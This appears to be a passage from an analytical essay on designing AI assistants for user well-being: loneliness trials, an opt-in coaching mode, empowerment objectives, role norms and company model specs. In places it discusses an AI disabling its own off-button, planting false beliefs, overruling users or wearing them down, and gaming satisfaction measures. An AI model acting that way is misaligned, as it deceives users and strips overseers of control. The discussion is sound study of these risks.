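The evidence for the effect is not conclusive. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel more sociable without AI. Those who gave it up for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day. Before the end, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the control group dropped out, though the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. Only 442 people answered the later survey. By then, the two-week group said they were using AI less than the control group, but usage records shared by some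 participants showed no significant difference. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so those who value it most were missing.

Whether the participants were better off also depends on the theory of welfare. They saw more people and felt less lonely, but their mood did not measurably improve. A hedonist might see little benefit, while someone who thinks friendship is good in itself might see the start of a friendship. Two weeks is too short to tell whether extra conversations become friendships, or to capture rare but important benefits of an assistant, such as spotting an unfair clause in a contract before someone signs it. The researchers measured how long people worked, which does not show how much they got done or how well.

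Another weakness of questionnaires is that a chatbot may change how people answer them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendly versions moved participants 14 points out of 100 toward seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool. Someone who starts to count a chatbot as company might report feeling less lonely while seeing fewer people. Researchers can check for this by also asking about behaviour. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the registration for the French trial, lists meals eaten alone and meetings with friends or relatives among its outcomes, and both changed in line with the loneliness scores.

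## Proposals to serve well-being without overriding choice

An assistant may flatter people to win their approval or overrule them for the sake of their welfare. Designers have tried to avoid both problems by training the assistant on how people fare later, protecting people's ability to choose, or holding the assistant to the standards of a role.

### An opt-in mode judged on later outcomes

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot providers should offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on. Current training would remain the default for coding, summaries and search, where people can judge an answer at once. The new mode is meant for relationships, habits and hard decisions. One of the paper's examples is a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages show romantic interest.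 "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but if the assistant repeats it for weeks, the user may put off looking honestly at the situation.

The user also chooses the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it gives a short reason based on the user's stated goals or on evidence. The user can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles. On the Thursday evening, a concierge would order the ice cream. A coach would mention the January rule and ask what had changed, then place the order if the user insisted.

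Developers would judge the mode by users' outcomes days or weeks later, such as less regret, more progress toward their goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. The assistant would watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It would first point out the pattern and suggest outside help only if the problem got worse.

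Anderson and colleagues argue against adding a coach button without changing the training, as some developers might prefer. They say a model trained for approval would keep drifting back toward agreement, whatever the button's setting.

### Tracing an outcome back to a reply

Suppose someone exchanges 200 messages with an assistant about leaving a job, and reports a month later that they have no regrets. Their report does not show which replies helped, or whether a friend's advice mattered more. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful, so developers end up using approval again.

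Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of signal that could help, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a score for each reply, based on behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. The second comes from a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, which take time to collect.

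Developers can use the predictions without changing what the assistant is ultimately trained to achieve. In potential-based shaping, they add a bonus after each reply:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the predicted outcome before the reply, Φ(s′) is the prediction after it, and γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 1 and the prediction starts at 0.5, an honest reply that raises it to 0.7 gets a bonus of 0.2, and a flattering reply that lowers it to 0.3 gets −0.2. When the real outcome arrives, the developers set Φ to 0, so the last bonus is −0.7 in the honest conversation and −0.3 in the flattering one. The bonuses add up to −0.5 in both, so any difference in total reward comes from the real outcome. A bad predictor can slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best. If the developers rewarded the prediction itself, the assistant could learn to write conversations that raised the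 prediction without improving the real outcome.

Shaping does not settle what counts as a good outcome. For studies of groups, Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement (absorption in what one is doing), relationships, meaning and accomplishment, so it resembles an objective list. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people to judge their lives as a whole by their own standards.

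Such questionnaires are better suited to comparing two versions of a chatbot than to training on individual replies. Several effects in the trials of feeds and chatbots were around 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A large company could run a trial that large for a new model, but not for every piece of advice. Follow-up surveys also raise privacy concerns, and many people will not answer them. The paper acknowledges these difficulties and recommends voluntary follow-ups that collect as little as possible. Companies would use them for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them.

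A delayed rating still comes from someone the assistant has influenced. An assistant can reduce regret by improving someone's decisions or by convincing them that a bad decision was right, as when Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and has no regrets. It can also increase their progress toward their goals by talking them into easier ones. Anderson and colleagues would therefore make truthfulness a separate target and set explicit limits on manipulation. Their paper proposes the mode but reports no trial of it, so how well these safeguards work is unknown.

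### Choice, reversibility and candy

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can override it. An assistant that argues and then complies is not paternalistic in the sense of acting against someone's expressed choice. They concede that defaults, labels and menu design can still steer people, and they want these audited.

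The paper's analogy of a diligent parent who does not give in to every request for candy fits this defence badly, because a parent can refuse, whereas the proposed coach must eventually give way. A mentor is a better comparison, because people can stop listening to a mentor.

The freedom to leave coach mode also limits its protection, since a user who can switch to concierge mode in two seconds will get little help resisting a craving. A company could make the switch take effect the next day, as the time limits did in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment. This would favor what the user wanted in January over what they want on Thursday, and the user would have to agree to it in advance. People who would benefit most from being challenged may also never turn coach mode on.

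### Empowerment in a small grid

An assistant could instead avoid judging people's goals and try to make more goals achievable. Researchers measure this with empowerment, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next:

empowerment(s) = max [H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)]

Here s is the present state, A is the person's next few actions and S is the state that follows them. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The difference is how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about S, and the maximum is over all the ways they could choose those actions. If the state that follows each sequence of actions is fully predictable, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states they can reach. If the results are random and their actions don't change the odds, it is 0.

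A person in the corner of a grid can stay put or move one square, but heavy blocks sit on both neighbouring squares. They can reach only the square they are on, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A robot can increase it without knowing where the person wants to go. If it moves one block out of the way, the person can reach two squares and has 1 bit. If it moves both, they can reach three and have about 1.58 bits.

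In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared a robot designed to increase a person's control over their environment with robots that tried to infer the person's goal. In one test, four blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid.

| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
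| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When inference failed, the robot had usually put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the robot no further clues. The empowering robot avoided this problem but took longer than a robot that had inferred the goal correctly.

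Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot that could not see the landing site. In one version, the copilot earned extra reward for keeping the craft in states from which it could reach many positions. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this version and 17% with an ordinary copilot. They said this version made parts of the task easier, but their sense of control did not differ significantly between the two after correcting for the number of questions.

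The extra reward had to be small. When the researchers gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go to more places than one that has landed. An objective meant to preserve the pilot's options therefore prevented the pilot from landing.

### Empowerment in kitchens and code editors

The original measure counts everything a person could do, including things they never would. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces it with effective empowerment, which is based on how the person actually behaves:

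E[Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, s⁺ is a state at some later time, and I is the information that the action gives about that state. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward. The average is taken over a wide range of possible goals, with none favoured in advance, so the result does not guarantee that a particular person will get what they want.

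The method did best in Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, an assistant trained this way scored 91 with a simulated cook, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward, and 5 for one using Du and colleagues' method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, its advantage over random actions was much smaller, at 8.4 to 6.0. The researchers did not test their method with real people.

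*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make. For each stretch of existing code, a language model estimates how likely each next piece is, and the assistant trains on the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. If the next three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the running products are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.405. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first two and leave the third to the programmer.

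In tests with simulated programmers, this training raised their success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% compared with a standard form of training. Eighteen real programmers then tried both the assistant and a version of the same model that lacked the training and was limited to short suggestions.

| Measure | Empowering assistant | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
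| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These results favour an assistant that interrupts less and stops at the right time. They come from a small study of competition-style problems, and the main measure is which assistant people preferred, so it partly measures approval.

The method also treats predictable actions as ones that people do not need to perform themselves. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could notice when someone would predictably do something and do it for them. This is convenient for closing brackets, but if a person orders ice cream every Thursday, an assistant built on this principle might place the order before they had a chance to reconsider.

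### People who want fewer options

Many good choices close off other options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer options for holidays. An assistant that maximised empowerment might discourage the family from having the child.

The January rule has the same structure. Suppose the person can choose crisps, ice cream, fruit or nothing on Thursday evening, which gives them log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The rule leaves fruit or nothing, which is 1 bit. An assistant that considered only that evening would oppose the rule. One that looked years ahead might support it, if better health gave the person more options than the rule removed. The answer therefore depends on the time horizon the designer picks.

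Effective empowerment gives a different answer. If a craving makes the person order ice cream every time, they score 0 bits, because an action that never varies carries no information. If they follow the rule and choose fruit half the time and nothing the other half, the score can reach 1 bit. The measure seems to favour the rule, but it cannot distinguish an addict from someone with a settled habit that they like, since a person who happily eats an apple every evening also scores 0. An assistant could also raise the score by making trivial actions matter, for instance by choosing the evening's music according to which hand the person used to open the door.

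Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise the information measure for having no clear link to achieving goals. Their alternative starts from a wide set of possible goals and estimates how likely the person is to attain each one:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

C(g) is the chance of attaining goal g, reduced if attaining it takes a long time. Squaring C(g) favours reliable options. Two goals that a person is certain to attain give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50% chance give log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

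Because this measure allows for mistakes, it does not favour very long menus. If people choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, the best menu has about six items and scores 1.09 bits. The engagement-maximising assistant's forty-snack menu would score 0.02 bits, hardly more than a single item. An assistant using this measure would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one of the paper's models, with a 10% chance of a slip at each step, the best policy is to ask once and then obey. Asking would catch a mistyped order, but someone with a craving would confirm it.

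The design can still justify refusing people's requests. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to supply something dangerous only if it believes the person will most probably not be harmed by it, since injury would reduce the person's future power. They also expect it to let people pause it in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate. The paper leaves open whether such behaviour is undesirable. Its analysis uses small models and includes no experiments on people.

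An assistant that helps one person choose may still reduce other people's choices. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to empower a user in grids that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids. In an office, a scheduling assistant might have a similar effect by booking all the good meeting rooms for a manager. Heitzig and Potham's full objective covers everyone affected and gives the most weight to those with the least power, but a personal assistant that followed it would sometimes work against its own user.

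### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up on finding a single quantity to maximise. They think learned rewards can work for narrow tasks, but that preferences are too changeable and dependent on context to guide a general assistant. They would instead have an AI meet standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. For a personal assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant.

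People already judge conduct this way. An accountant can serve a client well without knowing what would make the client's life go best. The standards also vary by role, so there are several reasonable ways to respond to the snack order. A good waiter would bring the ice cream without comment, while a good dietitian would mention the January rule. A friend might do either, depending on how the person's day has gone.

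A general assistant has no such tradition. It can be a shop assistant, a tutor and a confidant within ten minutes, and each role has different rules about when to speak up. A company could also choose the role to its own advantage. If it decided its assistant was a salesperson, recommending a second tub would count as good work. Professional norms can also be paternalistic. Doctors once commonly kept cancer diagnoses from patients for the patients' own good. Negotiation could correct such norms, but somebody must decide who takes part and what happens when they disagree.

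Training can also fail, because an assistant trained on judgements of good conduct may learn only to look like a good assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

| Design | What it measures | How an assistant could game it | What happens if the person insists on ice cream |
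|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being mode | Regret, progress, relationships and other later outcomes | Persuade people that they are satisfied, or lower their goals | It objects if the user chose a coach, then complies |
| Empowerment | How much the person's actions affect the future, or how many goals they can attain | Keep options open forever, or make trivial choices matter | It depends on the time horizon and the expected harm |
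| Role norms | Whether conduct meets an agreed standard | Imitate good conduct, or adopt a role with convenient rules | It depends on the role |

### Published rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that combine parts of these designs. OpenAI commits not to optimize for time on site, and Anthropic asks whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the assistant. Both rules count against an assistant that keeps people coming back without benefiting them.

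The companies differ more over long-term interests. Under Anthropic's rules, the January rule would count even if the user did not mention it on Thursday. OpenAI's rules lean more on instructions, so much would depend on which instruction the model treated as current. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes balancing "user autonomy with precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse" and expresses the hope that AI will "empower people to explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". "Empower" has its everyday meaning here and refers to removing needless refusals, which an assistant could do while making someone thoroughly dependent.

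Neither company's rules would clearly forbid the order, and an assistant following either set could reasonably ask a question first. Under Anthropic's reflection test, the model has to guess what the user would say after more thought.

Publishing rules also does not guarantee that a model will follow them, because training may reward something else, as it did in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues for publication because people need to know how AI systems should behave and "what tradeoffs they embody". Anderson and colleagues also want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for, and to rerun the same tests after every major update to see whether the model has become more flattering or more reluctant to help.

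### Overruling people for their own good

If an assistant aims at its user's welfare and believes it can judge that welfare better than the user can, it has a reason to treat the user's refusal as an error. In the off-switch model, such an assistant could sometimes do better by not asking the user. A more capable assistant will more often believe it is the better judge.

Its estimate also rests on a theory of the good that the user may reject. If a user wants to leave a comfortable job to join a strict religious order, a hedonist might count the lost pleasures, and a defender of an objective list might count the lost achievements. The user may think both miss what matters. Human advisers also rely on contested theories, but a client can find an adviser with a different one. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could press the same theory on all of them.

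Sharma and colleagues take this worry seriously, arguing that each person has to discover their own values and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, even when the aim is to help. They still leave room for relying on others. Deferring to someone is harmful, on their account, when it leads to false beliefs, value judgements that are not really one's own, or actions against one's values. Losing a skill is not always harmful, since someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost little that matters. This account is more neutral than a full theory of welfare, but it still gives authenticity a high priority, which the person joining the religious order might not.

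The best reply to the objection is that a company can use evidence about welfare to decide how its model should behave by default, for example by flattering people less, and still leave each decision to the user. The assistant could not override the user's right to decide, even for a better expected outcome. The company could also consider only harms that most theories of welfare recognise, such as false beliefs about one's health or the loss of all one's friends.

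A right to override the assistant prevents it from overruling people but not from wearing them down. An assistant that must comply in the end can still gain by arguing for twenty minutes or raising the subject when the user is tired. The right to override therefore needs to come with a limit on persuasion.

### Losing options without being overruled

An assistant that never overrules anyone might still leave people with less control over their lives. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, define agency as having several valuable future goals to choose from and the means to achieve them. They argue that an AI that aims to satisfy people's wants will tend to simplify those wants, because simple and predictable goals are easier to satisfy. People may not notice, since experiments show that they can be wrong about whether they are in control.

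Their simulations are meant to show that this can happen even when an AI is truthful and knows exactly how much the person values each success. In the simplest one, a person chooses at random among four actions. The actions succeed 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% of the time, and a success is worth 1, 4, 10 and 100 respectively, so each action is worth 1 on average. An AI that learned from the results still rated them as best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, because its estimates moved with each lucky or unlucky result.

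Mitelut and colleagues then let the person's values change over 10,000 choices. When only random outside influences changed them, the person kept choosing all four actions. When an AI also recommended the action it thought most valuable, and each recommendation made that action slightly more attractive, the person ended up choosing almost nothing else. Each of the AI's pushes was only 1/200 as strong as a random one. But random pushes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of size 1 typically move a value by about 100, while 10,000 pushes of 0.005 in the same direction move it by 50. The AI's support for the favoured action also grows as that action's value rises above the others. When the AI knew only the person's original values, the effect was smaller but did not disappear.

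The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value, so it cannot show how often they do. The simulated person ends up with more total reward than they had without the AI. A desire theorist could say they are better off, much as someone who drops three hobbies to concentrate on the piano may be. The loss of options counts against the AI only if having options is good in itself, or if the person might later need the lost ones.

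The proposed remedy scores agency separately from what people want and penalises the loss of any valuable goal. Suppose three careers are each worth 5 to someone, and an assistant's help would raise one to 13 and lower the others to 1.5 each. The unweighted total would rise from 15 to 16. If goals that lose value count at half weight, the new total is 13 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 14.5, which is below 15, so the assistant should withhold its help.

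That would be paternalistic if the person had asked for the help. Mitelut and colleagues accept much of this, because they want AI systems, rather than people, to do more of the work of assessing effects on agency. Their formula also counts only goals that promote well-being, so using it requires a theory of what is good for people. As a practical substitute, they suggest checking an AI's proposed actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such a check could stop an assistant from helping to silence someone, but it would be of little use in everyday situations.
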